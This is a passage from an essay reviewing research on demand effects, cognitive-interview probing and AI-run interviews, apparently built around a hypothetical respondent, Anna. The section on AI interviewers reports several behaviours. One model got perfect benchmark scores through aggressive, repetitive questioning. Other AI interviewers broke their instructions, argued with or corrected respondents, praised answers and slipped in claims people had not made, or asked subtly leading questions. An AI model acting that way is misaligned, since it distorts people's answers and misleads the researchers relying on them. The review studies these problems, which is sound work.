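a<sub>1</sub><sup>−</sup> − a<sub>0</sub><sup>+</sup> ≤ a<sub>1</sub> − a<sub>0</sub> ≤ a<sub>1</sub><sup>+</sup> − a<sub>0</sub><sup>−</sup>

Suppose people rate the importance of honesty out of 100, some after a ladder and some without one. After a ladder, the average is 70 among those who think the researcher expects low ratings and 76 among those who think he expects high ones. Without a ladder, the averages are 62 and 66. The ladder raised the ratings by at least 4 points (70 − 66) and at most 14 (76 − 62), so demand could not explain the whole increase.

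The method assumes that people go along with the researcher's wishes, and on average they did. De Quidt and colleagues applied it to eleven tasks, such as sharing money, taking risks and doing dull work, in seven online experiments with about 19,000 people. Stating an expectation moved behaviour by only 0.13 standard deviations on average. A stronger version, which began "You will do us a favor if you", moved it by 0.6, and by more than 1 in the most sensitive task. In the dull work, people valued pleasing the experimenter about as much as a 20 percent rise in pay.

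Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for demand in political surveys by repeating five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 people and telling some of them the hypothesis beforehand. In one, people chose between news stories after reading that the researchers expected them to prefer outlets friendly to their own party. On average, knowing the hypothesis did not detectably increase the size of the experiments' usual results. Adding a 25-cent bonus for supporting the hypothesis sometimes increased it, raising one result by 14 percentage points among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. The bonus made no detectable difference in samples from a commercial survey company.

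*Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) raises the possibility that people weren't paying attention, and Mummolo and Peterson's checks give it some support. About a third of people with no information about the hypothesis could pick it from a list. In the first two surveys, stating it outright raised that share by only 10 to 22 points. But people who correctly guessed the purpose of one experiment did not respond significantly more helpfully in the next, so inattention may not be the whole explanation.

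Other recent work reaches similar conclusions. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* covers a moral dilemma and attitudes towards social groups, which are closer to personal values than news stories are. Learning the hypothesis changed what participants thought the study was about, but not their judgements. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) reviewed the evidence and concluded that the potential impact of demand is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

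### From a screen to a conversation

These results should make researchers less quick to attribute every awkward finding to demand effects, but live interviews differ from online surveys in important ways. Mummolo and Peterson acknowledge that laboratory participants mostly pick up an experimenter's wishes from subtle cues during personal contact, and an automated survey removes that contact. A respondent also can't ignore an interviewer as easily as she can skip a paragraph on a screen.

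The evidence from face-to-face studies is mixed. De Quidt and colleagues cite one from Sierra Leone in which the presence of a white foreigner changed how much money people gave away. In another, an actor delivered the instructions in a way meant to create experimenter demand, but it did not.

Laddering also makes a different demand from the survey experiments, where participants learned which result the researcher hoped for and then chose among fixed options. Anna may not know which value the interviewer hopes to hear, but she knows that he wants another reason. The experiments give some reason to doubt that she would pretend to fear loneliness to please him. They provide little evidence about whether she would come up with a reason when she has none, because no participant had to give one.

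Applying the bounds to Anna raises a further difficulty. The method assumes each person has a natural response, which demand pushes up or down. If Anna has to construct her reason on the spot, her natural response is whatever she would construct for an interviewer with no apparent aim. The method could estimate how far demand had moved people from that response, but not whether they had held the reason before.

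### An experiment to separate demand from construction

Researchers could separate the two influences better by varying the number of whys and the interviewer's apparent aim independently. Interviewers would ask half the respondents one why-question about honesty with friends and the other half five. Within each half, some interviewers would seem interested in emotional needs and others in practical benefits. Respondents asked only one why-question would spend the remaining time describing occasions when they had been honest, so that all interviews took the same time. Coders who didn't know which condition each respondent was in would then judge whether that person's last reason was emotional.

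These invented percentages show how the share of emotional answers might look under three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | One why, practical aim | One why, emotional aim | Five whys, practical aim | Five whys, emotional aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the aim matters | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Only the number of whys matters | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| More whys strengthen the demand | 20 | 30 | 20 | 60 |

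In the last row, the gap between the two aims grows from 10 points to 40. That would be good evidence that people use the later questions to work out what the interviewer wants.

The middle row would be harder to interpret. Asking why five times might lead people to construct emotional reasons, to recover reasons they didn't give when asked once, or simply to give more abstract answers. To check for construction, the researchers could also vary the opening question, starting some ladders from honesty about a friend's work and others from honesty about one's own feelings.

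A week later, a different research team could ask everyone about honesty again on an anonymous form. People who had only been telling the interviewer what he wanted to hear should drop the answer, while those who had come to believe it should be more likely to keep it. The second survey still would not divide the answers neatly, because Anna might believe in a connection the interviewer had prompted even long after she had forgotten him.

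It is unclear whether anyone has run such an experiment. Tetlock and colleagues varied the listener but did not ask repeated why-questions, while de Quidt's and Mummolo's teams varied the researcher's apparent aim but did not ask for reasons. The experiment would also be expensive. If the apparent aim shifted answers by 0.13 standard deviations, as the weaker statements did online, researchers would need roughly 1,860 interviews for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. If the shift were 0.6, about 90 would be enough. Testing whether extra whys strengthen the effect would usually take several times as many interviews.

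## What survey testing has learned about probing

Before sending a questionnaire to thousands of people, survey researchers often try it on ten or so, asking follow-up questions about how each person understood the questions and arrived at the answers. They call this cognitive interviewing, and they reword any question that causes problems. If the follow-up questions create problems themselves, the researchers waste money and may replace a good question with a worse one, so some have run experiments to find out how often this happens.

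Their follow-ups, or probes, mostly concern what a question meant to someone, which is a simpler matter than why Anna values honesty. But like Anna, the respondent has given an answer that seemed fine to her, and the interviewer wants to hear more about it.

### Thinking aloud and answering probes

Suppose a draft survey asks Anna how often she saw a health care professional last year. The interviewer could ask her to think aloud as she works out the answer. If she says "the dentist in March, then the flu jab, so twice", he learns that she counts dentists. Or he could let her answer first and then ask a probe, such as "What do you think 'health care professional' means in this question?" According to *Design of multiple open-ended probes in cognitive online pretests using web probing*, both methods aim to find out how people reach their answers and whether they interpret the question as its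 designers intended.

People think aloud while they do the task, but a probe usually comes afterward, either right after the answer or at the end of the survey. A late probe doesn't interrupt the survey, but by then people may have forgotten what they were thinking, and other questions can influence what they say. *Response Burden and Response Quality in Web Probing* (Hadler, 2025) tested this with three questions about quality of life. People who answered open-ended probes later were more likely to draw on cues from the questions in between. This didn't happen when they chose from a list of answers.

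Laddering interviewers face the same risk when they leave a stalled ladder and come back to it. If Anna has talked about her family in the meantime, she may attribute her honesty to her upbringing because the subject is fresh in her mind.

### Why an explanation takes extra thinking

Ericsson and Simon, who defended verbal reports against Nisbett and Wilson's doubts, also explained when talking about a thought should leave it undisturbed. In their theory, people can report what is in working memory, the small amount of information they are holding in mind. Someone multiplying 36 by 24 in her head has to remember 720 and 144 anyway, so saying the numbers aloud adds no new step. Someone describing a mental picture needs extra time to find the words, but this shouldn't change the course of her thinking.

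A request for an explanation is different because it can require thinking that the person wouldn't otherwise have done. If a researcher asks someone why she multiplied by 20 first, she probably isn't holding the reason in mind, so she has to search her memory for it or work it out.

When a fact comes to mind automatically, the person can't observe how it got there, so they have nothing to report. Conrad and Blair (2004), in *Aspects of data quality in cognitive interviews*, warn that pressing for details then could lead people to rationalise or embellish. They also think people are less able to report accurately on "why" questions and preferences than on tasks with a series of distinct mental steps, such as planning a chess move.

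Reactivity is a change in people's thoughts, attitudes or behaviour caused by measuring them. In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best looked for it in 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked during a task with people who did it in silence. Thinking aloud made almost no difference to performance (r = −0.03, where 0 means no effect), but people who had to describe or explain their thinking did better than those who stayed silent. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a 2019 review, notes some evidence that the effect of thinking aloud depends on the task.

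*Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023) adds two studies, with 201 people in all, that used trick questions. One question was what place a runner is in after passing the person in second. The answer is second, though "first" is tempting. People who thought aloud did no worse than a control group.

The better performance that comes from explaining is a problem for a researcher who wants to see how people ordinarily think. Conrad and Blair point out that if talking helps people in the test answer a question, the researcher may miss a difficulty that people in the real survey will have.

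Every question in a ladder asks for an explanation, so on Ericsson and Simon's account, Anna's answers will include some thinking that she does only because the interviewer asked. The meta-analysis supports this, but it measured performance on tasks, so it can't show whether explaining a value improves or worsens someone's understanding of it. Extra thinking doesn't always help. Wilson and Schooler's students agreed less with the experts about jam after explaining their opinions.

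Thinking aloud can't simply replace laddering, because valuing honesty isn't a task with a start and a finish. But an interviewer could ask Anna to think aloud while she decides whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth, and note which considerations she mentions unprompted. If she never mentioned loneliness, that would be some evidence against the reason at the top of her ladder, though people don't say everything they think.

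### Problems that may not exist

Conrad and Blair studied whether people who heard the same interview would agree that it had revealed a problem with a survey question. Eight interviewers each conducted five interviews, using a questionnaire with 49 main questions. Four were experienced and worked as they normally did. The researchers trained the other four, who had less experience, for two days in a more restrained method, which was to have respondents think aloud and to probe only after a sign of difficulty, such as a long silence. A typical probe was "You took some time to answer; can you tell me why?" Four coders also listened to all the interviews and made their own judgements.

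The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa (κ), which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. If p<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which two people agree and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance, then:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Suppose two listeners each find a problem in 20 of 100 answers. By chance they would agree on 68 answers (4 where both find a problem and 64 where neither does). If they agree on 78, κ is (0.78 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.31. In that case, only 9 of the 20 problems each listener found were also found by the other.

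In the experiment, the average agreement between interviewers and coders was also κ = 0.31, with 0.24 for the experienced interviewers' usual method and 0.38 for the restrained one. The experienced interviewers probed 4.2 times as often and reported 1.5 times as many problems. The coders didn't agree much with one another either. On average, at least one of the four found 0.42 problems per question, but at least two found the same problem only 0.09 times per question, and all four only 0.004 times.

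These results don't show which problems were real. The restrained interviewers may have missed some, and the two groups differed in experience as well as method. But the kind of probe plausibly explains some of the disagreement. Of the experienced interviewers' probes, 36 percent asked what particular words meant when the respondent had shown no sign of misunderstanding them, compared with 5 percent of the restrained interviewers' probes. For example, one interviewer asked a respondent to define "just a family matter" after a question about how the police treat domestic violence. A person can understand a phrase well enough to answer the question and still define it poorly. Similarly, Anna may understand well why honesty matters in a particular friendship and still struggle to state a general reason.

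In *Inside the Black Box*, Garas, Blair and Conrad (2003) examined 20 interviews turn by turn, all conducted by experienced interviewers. In one, a man said that getting AIDS was an "extremely serious" threat to a person's health. When the interviewer asked what he thought the question was asking, he said he was "kind of confused", because the answer might depend on the person's size, age and health. He may have been unsure all along, but he hadn't shown it until the interviewer asked.

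Probes about meaning were the most common kind, and only about 10 percent of those the researchers analysed led the respondent to describe a specific problem. Garas and colleagues then compared two groups of problems: those respondents described after showing some sign of trouble, and those they described only after an unprompted probe. At least one of four independent judges accepted 79 percent of the first group (23 of 29) and 54 percent of the second (14 of 26). The interviewers accepted 76 percent of the first group and 62 percent of the second. Garas and colleagues call both differences significant, but in a standard chi-squared test on these counts, only the judges' difference is significant, and only narrowly.

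Garas and colleagues' explanation, based on Grice's rules of conversation, is that a respondent may take an unprompted probe as a sign that her answer was faulty and look for a problem to report.

In *Sources of Error in Cognitive Interviews*, Conrad and Blair (2009) looked more closely at false alarms, cases in which the interviewer believed there was a problem but most of the judges did not. They compared interviewers who probed only about what respondents had explicitly reported with interviewers who probed whenever they thought it appropriate. The first group again found fewer problems but with better agreement. Interviewers in both groups were prone to false alarms when they probed beyond what the respondent had said, which makes it harder to attribute the false alarms to differences between the groups.

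The same article also reports a more encouraging result for survey testing: although the judges often disagreed about individual answers, once they had heard all the interviews they reached fairly consistent conclusions about which questions most needed repair.

### Suggesting the answer

A probe can also distort answers more when it names a possible answer. Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, tested this with a draft health survey that included questions about values. One asked how important it was to respondents that people be judged by their own actions and not their families'. Some respondents were then given a directive probe, which asked whether they had thought mainly about being judged by strangers. Others were given an open probe, which asked who they had pictured doing the judging. The researchers wrote 45 such pairs,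 and for the directive probes they chose interpretations that few people would think of by themselves.

They analysed 67 interviews, 41 with directive probes and 26 with open ones:

| Response to the probe | Directive probe | Open probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gave only the unlikely interpretation | 38.6% | 9.6% |
| Gave the unlikely interpretation and another | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| Gave a different interpretation | 13.3% | 74.1% |
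| Just said no | 41.6% | – |

Conrad and colleagues emphasise the first row, where directive probes produced the unlikely interpretation four times as often as open probes. Adding the second row reduces the difference to about two to one (45.2 percent against 22.8). This may understate the effect of directive probes, because interviewers could read out a list of options that included the unlikely interpretation if a respondent had trouble with an open probe. In either comparison, many of the people who said yes had probably not interpreted the question that way.

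People without a bachelor's degree agreed with 53 percent of the directive probes, compared with 31 percent for people with one. Education made little difference with open probes. The researchers suspect that people agreed mainly to save effort, because saying yes is easier than describing what they had in mind. They had also expected more agreement from Latino respondents, for whom politeness in conversation may be especially important, but didn't find it.

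The respondents were describing how they had understood a question moments earlier. If people can be wrong about that after a suggestion, an interviewer who asks Anna "Is it that you're afraid of being alone?" has good reason to distrust a yes. Anna would be describing years of her life, and she may have no clear memory to check her answer against.

### Written probes in web surveys

Researchers can also put probes in an online questionnaire, usually as a question with a text box. This removes the interviewer's tone and facial expressions, but also the encouragement. Behr and Neuert (2023) report that more people leave web probes unanswered, that their answers are shorter, and that a scripted probe can't follow up on an incomplete answer, though a chatbot could. Even so, they report that web probes and face-to-face interviews reveal very similar problems and lead to the same revisions. The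 interviewer's presence therefore can't be the main source of the problems revealed in cognitive interviews. Some of them may still not be real, because written probes also ask people to explain answers they were happy with.

In *The Effects of Open-Ended Probes on Closed Survey Questions in Web Surveys*, Hadler tested whether written probes affect the rest of a survey. She randomly assigned people to answer the same questions with or without open-ended probes. People who got probes were more likely to abandon the survey and to go back and change earlier answers. In most cases, though, the probes didn't affect how people processed or answered the survey questions.

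This is fairly strong evidence that not every request for an explanation distorts what follows, and it agrees with Blumenau's finding that giving reasons barely changed British voters' opinions. The revised answers are harder to interpret, because someone who changes an answer after explaining it may be correcting a careless answer or making it fit the explanation. A researcher studying values would want to keep both the original and revised answers.

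More probes don't seem to tire people quickly. In *Effects of the Number of Open-Ended Probing Questions on Response Quality*, Neuert and Lenzner varied how many open-ended probes people received in an online pretest. More probes didn't make people less satisfied with the survey or reduce answer quality on any of six measures, which included unanswered probes, dropouts and answer length in words.

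But these probes were spread over different survey questions, whereas a ladder keeps asking about the last answer. *The Influence of Topic Interest and Interactive Probing on Responses* describes something closer to a ladder's second step. People answered an open question and then received a follow-up about their answer. The follow-up improved some answers, particularly from people who were very interested in the topic. Many people had skipped the first question, and even more skipped the follow-up, especially those with less interest. The researchers advise using such follow-ups for only a few key questions. A written ladder with five steps could easily overrepresent people who like talking about their values.

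### The case for probing

Practitioners know that probes can influence people, but many think that relying on people to think aloud without them is worse. Gordon Willis and Paul Beatty, who wrote some of the standard guidance on cognitive interviewing, point out that many people find thinking aloud difficult and wander off the subject. A probe directs them to the part of the question that the researcher needs to understand. A probe asked after the answer also can't change how the person arrived at it.

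Kristen Miller, another survey methodologist, defends even freer probing. Conrad quotes her in his slides, *Reaction to Kristen Miller's Cognitive Interviewing*, as saying that interviewers should ask "whatever questions are necessary to fill in gaps or address apparent contradictions". Miller argues that people interpret questions through their own experience. A question about gum disease, for example, is much easier for people who go to the dentist. An interviewer who kept silent might never find out why someone else found it hard.

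Conrad agrees about the role of experience but disagrees with Miller's suggestion that analysts can remove the interviewer's influence afterwards. An interviewer can easily draw attention to one topic and away from another, and the transcript won't show what the respondent would otherwise have said. Conrad also wants evidence that different analysts would reach the same conclusions.

Practitioners have some evidence that their method works. Conrad and Blair describe a 1997 study in which Willis and Susan Schechter used cognitive interviews to predict how five survey questions would perform in the field. They compared answers to the original questions with answers to revised versions. The results confirmed the predictions for four questions and partly confirmed the fifth. Conrad and Blair note that some of the credit may belong to the people who rewrote the questions. The study was also small,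 but it checked the interviews' findings against real survey results, which laddering studies rarely do.

### Which rules carry over to values

Taking the answer first and probing afterwards suits values well, because Maio and Olson found that analysing reasons can change how people rate a value. Committing to a rating may make Anna's later thinking simpler, as it did for people in Tetlock's experiment, but without an early rating nobody could tell whether the interview had changed anything.

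Open wording matters at least as much when probing people's values as when probing how they understood a question. Conrad and colleagues would still let an interviewer check a specific interpretation if the respondent had already stated or implied it. Likewise, after Anna says her friends can rely on her, a laddering interviewer could ask "Do you mean that they can trust what you say?", but he shouldn't bring up loneliness if she hasn't mentioned or implied it. "Why is that important to you?" is acceptable because it suggests no particular answer, although it still presupposes that she has a further reason.

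It is less clear whether an interviewer should probe only when the respondent shows some difficulty. Laddering questions, like the restrained probes in Conrad and Blair's experiments, are always about something the respondent has said. But a laddering interviewer asks even about clear answers, which the interviewers in those experiments let stand. If he probed only at signs of difficulty, he would follow up if Anna said "it's sort of important, for various reasons", but not if she said "so they can rely on me". He would probably collect fewer constructed reasons, but he would also miss real ones, because people can give a fluent answer that leaves out most of what matters to them. That loss may be acceptable to a researcher who wants only well-supported reasons, but much less so to a therapist.

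Interviewers should be more willing to accept that a person has nothing to report. Conrad and Blair told their restrained interviewers to do nothing in such cases. They point out that when people can't report on a process, the researcher has no data about it, and the process may still have problems. Laddering interviewers could treat "no particular reason" the same way, instead of waiting in silence for a better answer.

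Survey researchers guard against false alarms about single respondents mainly by looking for patterns across many interviews, which works because everyone receives the same question. This helps little with one person's values. Interviewing more people about honesty would show what people commonly say about it, but wouldn't correct a mistake about Anna. Survey researchers can also reword a question and see whether the problem goes away. The nearest equivalent with Anna is to use her stated reason to predict how frank she will be in a new situation, such as with the friend who is about to emigrate, and then see what she does.

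## Interviews conducted by AI

An AI interviewer is a language model that asks questions and chooses its follow-ups from the respondent's answers. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* that running the model cost less than one cent per interview. At that price, a researcher can ask thousands of people "why is that important to you?" in a few days. If the question leads people to construct reasons, it will now do so in thousands of interviews.

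### Choosing the next question

The simplest systems use a single model. Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) built one, described in *Conversations at Scale*, in which a program sends the model a page or two of instructions and the whole conversation so far, and the model writes the next question. Like a laddering manual, the instructions include "Why is this important to you?" as an example of a good follow-up. The model should find out why people hold their views and where those views came from, but it must never suggest an answer, "not even a broad theme". If someone can't answer, the model should try the question again from a different angle before moving on, so a person who has no further reason will probably have to say so twice.

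Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell (2026), in *LadderTeam*, automated laddering itself, for feedback on software. Their system starts when someone looks at a draft of a screen and says something vague, such as "Something feels off". A human facilitator picks out the vague phrase, and the system offers the user four possible meanings. The one she chooses becomes the topic of the interview. These steps then repeat:

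1. A model labels her latest answer. In the version closest to ordinary laddering, the labels are attribute, consequence and value.
2. A program with fixed rules checks whether the chain is complete, stuck or going in a circle.
3. Another model, the "Judge", scores the last question and answer. It flags repetition and any drift away from the topic, and suggests a tactic.
4. The interviewing model writes the next question. If the researchers have switched the Judge on fully, the interviewing model has to use the suggested tactic.
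5. The user answers.

In one of LadderTeam's examples, a user complains that a table on a health dashboard doesn't show the right data. The ladder leads to a request to add height, weight and body mass index, and to the purpose of that request, which is to meet the targets that billing depends on. But in the version with the three labels, a "value" is a concrete change that programmers can make, so the ladder may end with the new columns. That is sensible for software, where the team needs to know what to build, but it means that LadderTeam's results provide little evidence about finding values such as Anna's honesty.

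### When the program stops

LadderTeam ends the interview once the chain has at least one answer with each of those three labels, a consequence comes before the value, and the chain is at least three steps deep. Another version, called 5-Whys, ends it when the model labels an answer as the root cause or the chain reaches a set depth. The program also stops the interview if it detects a circle. One of van Rekom and Wierenga's students thought that feeling fine and performing properly served each other, and the program would treat that circle as a fault in the interview.

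Other systems use different rules for when to stop. In *AInterviewer* (2026), a separate model decides after each follow-up question whether there have been enough. The interviewer in *SparkMe* (2026) works through a list of subtopics, adds new ones that come up, and finishes when none are left. Geiecke and Jaravel's model sends a hidden code to close the chat when it has covered its outline or the person wants to stop. None of these rules depends on whether the person has reached something she values for its own sake.

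Aithal and colleagues tested LadderTeam mainly on scripted users. The researchers wrote every answer in advance, ending with one that stated what the user really needed. The user moved on to the next answer when a question built on her own words, and repeated something unhelpful when the question was generic. The researchers wrote two scripts, one for a reluctant user and one for a terse user. They ran each script three times with every combination of four models, three interview methods and three software problems, for a total of 216 interviews.

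Of these, 214 (99.1 percent) reached an end state, but only 175 (81.0 percent) produced the scripted final answer. When interviewers missed it, they had usually mistaken an answer from the middle of the chain for the last one and stopped too early. In the 5-Whys interviews with the terse user, two of the models stopped after an average of four turns and got the final answer six times out of nine. They still got a perfect score for efficiency, because the score is the minimum number of turns, four, divided by the average number taken, and doesn't account for whether the interviewer got the final answer.

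The test is less informative about real people, because a scripted user always has a final answer before the interview begins, and nobody knows whether Anna does. The test makes it easy to see when an interviewer gives up too soon, but not when it pushes too far, since a scripted user never makes up a reason to satisfy the interviewer. Aithal and colleagues noticed that one model, GPT-5.5, got some of its perfect results through aggressive and repetitive questioning. Such pressure doesn't change a scripted user's answers, but many of the students in Royzman's interviews withdrew good reasons under pressure. A fairer test would include some scripted users who run out of reasons after two answers, and would mark the interviewer down for continuing.

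The choice of model can change where a ladder ends. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, had prepared instructions for GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out. In trials with the same instructions, GPT-5 asked so many follow-ups that the interviews became far too long, so the researchers went back to GPT-4o. In the main study, an AI interviewed 571 people in Germany about migration. Those who typed gave shorter and shorter answers after about the tenth turn, apparently because they were tired, so fatigue alone could easily end a long typed ladder.

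### One why-question against an AI interview

Austin and colleagues tested whether an AI interview changes what people think. In December 2024 they asked 2,243 Americans about two policies: letting undocumented immigrants stay legally if they meet certain requirements, and raising tariffs. They randomly assigned people to five conditions:

- rating both policies on seven-point scales, with no follow-up
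- rating each policy and then answering one fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?"
- rating each policy and then having an AI interview about it
- having the AI interview about each policy before rating it
- having the AI interviews without any ratings

Everyone then answered questions about politics and their personality, and rated both policies at the end of the survey. The researchers told the AI interviewer to probe for specific reasons, ask at most three follow-ups, ask one question at a time and avoid leading people.

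People who had an AI interview wrote more than twice as much as those who answered the fixed question, and gave more reasons. Many of those who rated the policies before explaining themselves also changed their ratings by the end of the survey. Some people change their ratings without any follow-up, so the last two rows of the table show the increase over the group that had none, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

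| | Immigration | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reasons per person, AI interview compared with one fixed why | 0.75 (0.65 to 0.85) | 0.63 (0.53 to 0.72) |
| Extra people changing their rating after one fixed why | 6 points (2 to 11) | 3 points (−1 to 7) |
| Extra people changing their rating after an AI interview | 13 points (9 to 18) | 8 points (4 to 11) |

Explaining a view made people's ratings less consistent, and the ratings that changed after an AI interview tended to move away from the middle of the scale. The researchers had expected the opposite in both cases. On a measure from −3 to 3, the average shift after an AI interview was 0.064 for immigration and 0.045 for tariffs, compared with people who had no follow-up. These shifts are tiny, and the fixed question produced shifts of 0.057 and 0.024, with overlapping intervals. The study therefore gives little reason to think that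 an AI interview polarises people more than a single "why" does.

The evidence that AI interviews unsettle people's answers is better, but it doesn't show what causes this. The AI interview took longer than the fixed condition and had more questions, which were tailored to each person. The interviewer was also instructed to find out whether people were open to counter-arguments. Someone who has just considered what might change her mind may well change it, whether or not she has given any reasons. This may partly explain why Blumenau, who only asked people to write down their reasons, found almost no effect. All the ratings came from one sitting, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

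A condition with three fixed whys would have helped to separate these influences. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) describes a similar control. An AI interviewer asked each person three to five follow-ups based on earlier answers, and one group also answered four fixed follow-ups.

The AI interviewer in Austin and colleagues' study broke its instructions in about half of the interviews. In more than 95 percent of those cases it asked two questions at once, and a little over 60 percent of people who got a double question answered both parts. It corrected people in about 6 percent of interviews and argued with them in about 5 percent. These figures come from another language model that read the transcripts, and the researchers thought the figures for correcting and arguing were probably too high.

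Asking two questions at once can spoil a ladder. Suppose an interviewer asks Anna why it matters that her friends can rely on her, and whether she feels the same about colleagues. If she says "I'd hate to let people down at work", an analyst could easily record this as her reason for wanting her friends to rely on her.

### Human interviewers and plain forms

Geiecke and Jaravel had sociologists compare AI interviewers with trained human ones. Four PhD students or recent PhD graduates interviewed respondents face to face or by typing, and an AI interviewer did the same by voice or by typing. Eight sociology PhD students then graded the transcripts from 1 (as good as the worst human expert) to 5 (as good as the best), without being told which kind of interview each one came from. They gave each interview two grades, one comparing it with what an expert could do in an online chat and the other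 with what an expert could do in person.

| Interview | Compared with an expert in an online chat | Compared with an expert in person |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| AI, typed | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Human, typed | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, the AI interviewer was clearly competent. The sociologists could judge from a transcript whether the questions were good and the answers detailed, but they could not know whether the answers were true or whether the person had thought of them before the interview.

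AI and human interviewers also seem to make different mistakes. In a small study with university students, Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues (2024), in an earlier paper also titled *AI Conversational Interviewing*, compared six interviews by students with five by GPT-4. The students broke the guidelines 64 times per interview and the AI 72 times. The students accounted for 75 percent of the cases in which an interviewer suggested an answer. The AI accounted for 88 percent of the failures to follow up on a surprising or unclear answer, and for 67 percent of the cases in which an interviewer passed judgement on an answer, usually by praising it. Eleven interviews are too few to establish how common these mistakes are.

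In most comparisons, people give longer answers to an AI interviewer than on ordinary forms. When Geiecke and Jaravel asked people what makes their lives meaningful, those who had an AI interview wrote 142 percent more words than those who filled in text boxes. Word counts are a crude measure, though. In the German migration study, people who spoke their answers used about twice as many words as people who typed them, but they almost certainly didn't have twice as many reasons.

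In *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (2023), Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues had 399 people discuss the values that AI systems should follow, either with one of two chatbots based on language models or with one that asked fixed questions. The answers were clear and relevant but rarely revealed a person's specific motives. According to Geiecke and Jaravel, people liked the adaptive chatbot better than the fixed one but did not give it richer answers. Newer models may do better, but a 2025 review of AI voice interviewers, *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, described the evidence on the quality of AI follow-up questions as inconclusive.

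*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these comparisons. In July 2024, 1,800 Americans answered questions about the country's most important problem, the economy, their news sources and their jobs. A chatbot asked some of them one follow-up per question, such as what aspect of inflation mattered most. The chatbot used a model from the GPT-3 family, which was already old by then.

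With follow-ups, people's answers about the country's problems and the economy were much more likely to include specific details and explanations, but they were no more complete or relevant. The researchers also measured how much each person's wording differed from everyone else's. Follow-ups didn't increase this difference and sometimes reduced it, which the researchers took as a sign that the extra text may not have introduced many new ideas. That could be right, but the measure tends to fall as answers get longer, and people can state a new reason in ordinary words.

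The chatbot followed up on all but 1 to 4 percent of answers, depending on the question, so it hardly distinguished between answers that needed a follow-up and those that didn't. The interviewers in Conrad and Blair's study who probed only after some sign of difficulty would have asked far fewer questions. An AI interviewer could follow the same rule if it were designed to.

### Praise, leading questions and summaries

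Zhang, Kim and colleagues examined 428 turns by an AI interviewer that spoke with 15 students about their use of AI (*When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, 2026). The researchers gave it only brief instructions to see how it would behave by default. It asked students to say more about something they had said in 4.9 percent of its turns. Much more often, it simply acknowledged the answer, and some students found its repeated "wow, that's interesting" hollow.

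Some of the interviewer's praise added claims that the person hadn't made. When one student said that companies might use AI to create simulations for training new employees, the interviewer called these great examples and added that AI could "definitely speed up learning processes". The equivalent in a ladder about honesty would be to tell Anna that honesty definitely makes friendships stronger and then ask her why strong friendships matter. She might accept the claim just to keep the conversation moving, and it would become a rung in her ladder. Zhang and colleagues recommend praising the effort a person puts into an answer without commenting on the opinion. They had no comparison group, so they couldn't tell whether the interviewer's endorsements changed what anyone said.

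People may also feel less pressure with an AI interviewer than with a human one. Five of the 15 students said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was observing or judging them. But one said she "didn't feel the need to delve deeper" into her answers. If these reactions are common, AI interviews may produce fewer answers meant to impress the interviewer, but also fewer that people had to think hard about.

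A follow-up question can be leading without sounding like it. While developing their chatbot, Cuevas and colleagues tested it on an imaginary software engineer who said that he didn't care about fairness and that performance mattered most. The model restated this correctly, then asked him for an example in which fairness depends on performance. He had ranked the two but hadn't said they were connected. A real engineer would probably have found an example, and an analyst might then have concluded that he saw performance as a means to fairness.

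Barari and colleagues have experimental evidence that summaries carry a similar risk. In one condition, the chatbot sorted each answer into a category and asked the person to confirm the category, for example by asking whether the answer was about the cost of living. Human coders later sorted a sample of the same answers. The table shows how often people accepted the chatbot's category and how often the coders agreed with it.

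| Question | Respondents accepted | Coders agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem | 96% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is good or bad | 96% | 91% |
| Reason for that view of the economy | 96% | 67% |
| News source | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

Barari and colleagues think that many people said yes to categories that didn't fit. The coders put 10 to 40 percent of answers under "none of the above", while respondents chose that option less than 5 percent of the time. It is hard to believe that nearly everyone's answer fit a category on the researchers' list. Some of the gap probably arose because respondents knew what they had meant and the coders had to guess, especially for reasons, which people often leave half-stated.

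So an AI interviewer that sums up Anna's reasons and asks "Is that correct?" will probably get a yes if the summary is roughly right, and sometimes when it is wrong. To guard against the model's misunderstandings, Cuevas and colleagues had their chatbot show people a summary of the conversation, which they could confirm or contest. This would be a better safeguard if people had to do more than agree, for instance by choosing between two summaries or crossing out anything they didn't say.

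Barari and colleagues didn't investigate whether people went on to believe the categories they had accepted. To find out, researchers could alter half of the summaries by adding a reason the person never gave, then ask everyone about their reasons again a week later on a plain form. This would extend the experiments with swapped questionnaire answers from opinions to reasons. The researchers would have to tell participants about the deception afterwards.

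### Better access or more production

Two things could explain the extra reasons in Austin and colleagues' study. People who see a single text box may type only the first reason that comes to mind, even though they have others that a few more questions would bring out. Or the people interviewed may have had only one reason, and thought of another because the interviewer kept asking. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know what motivated people, or who plans to train an AI system on their answers.

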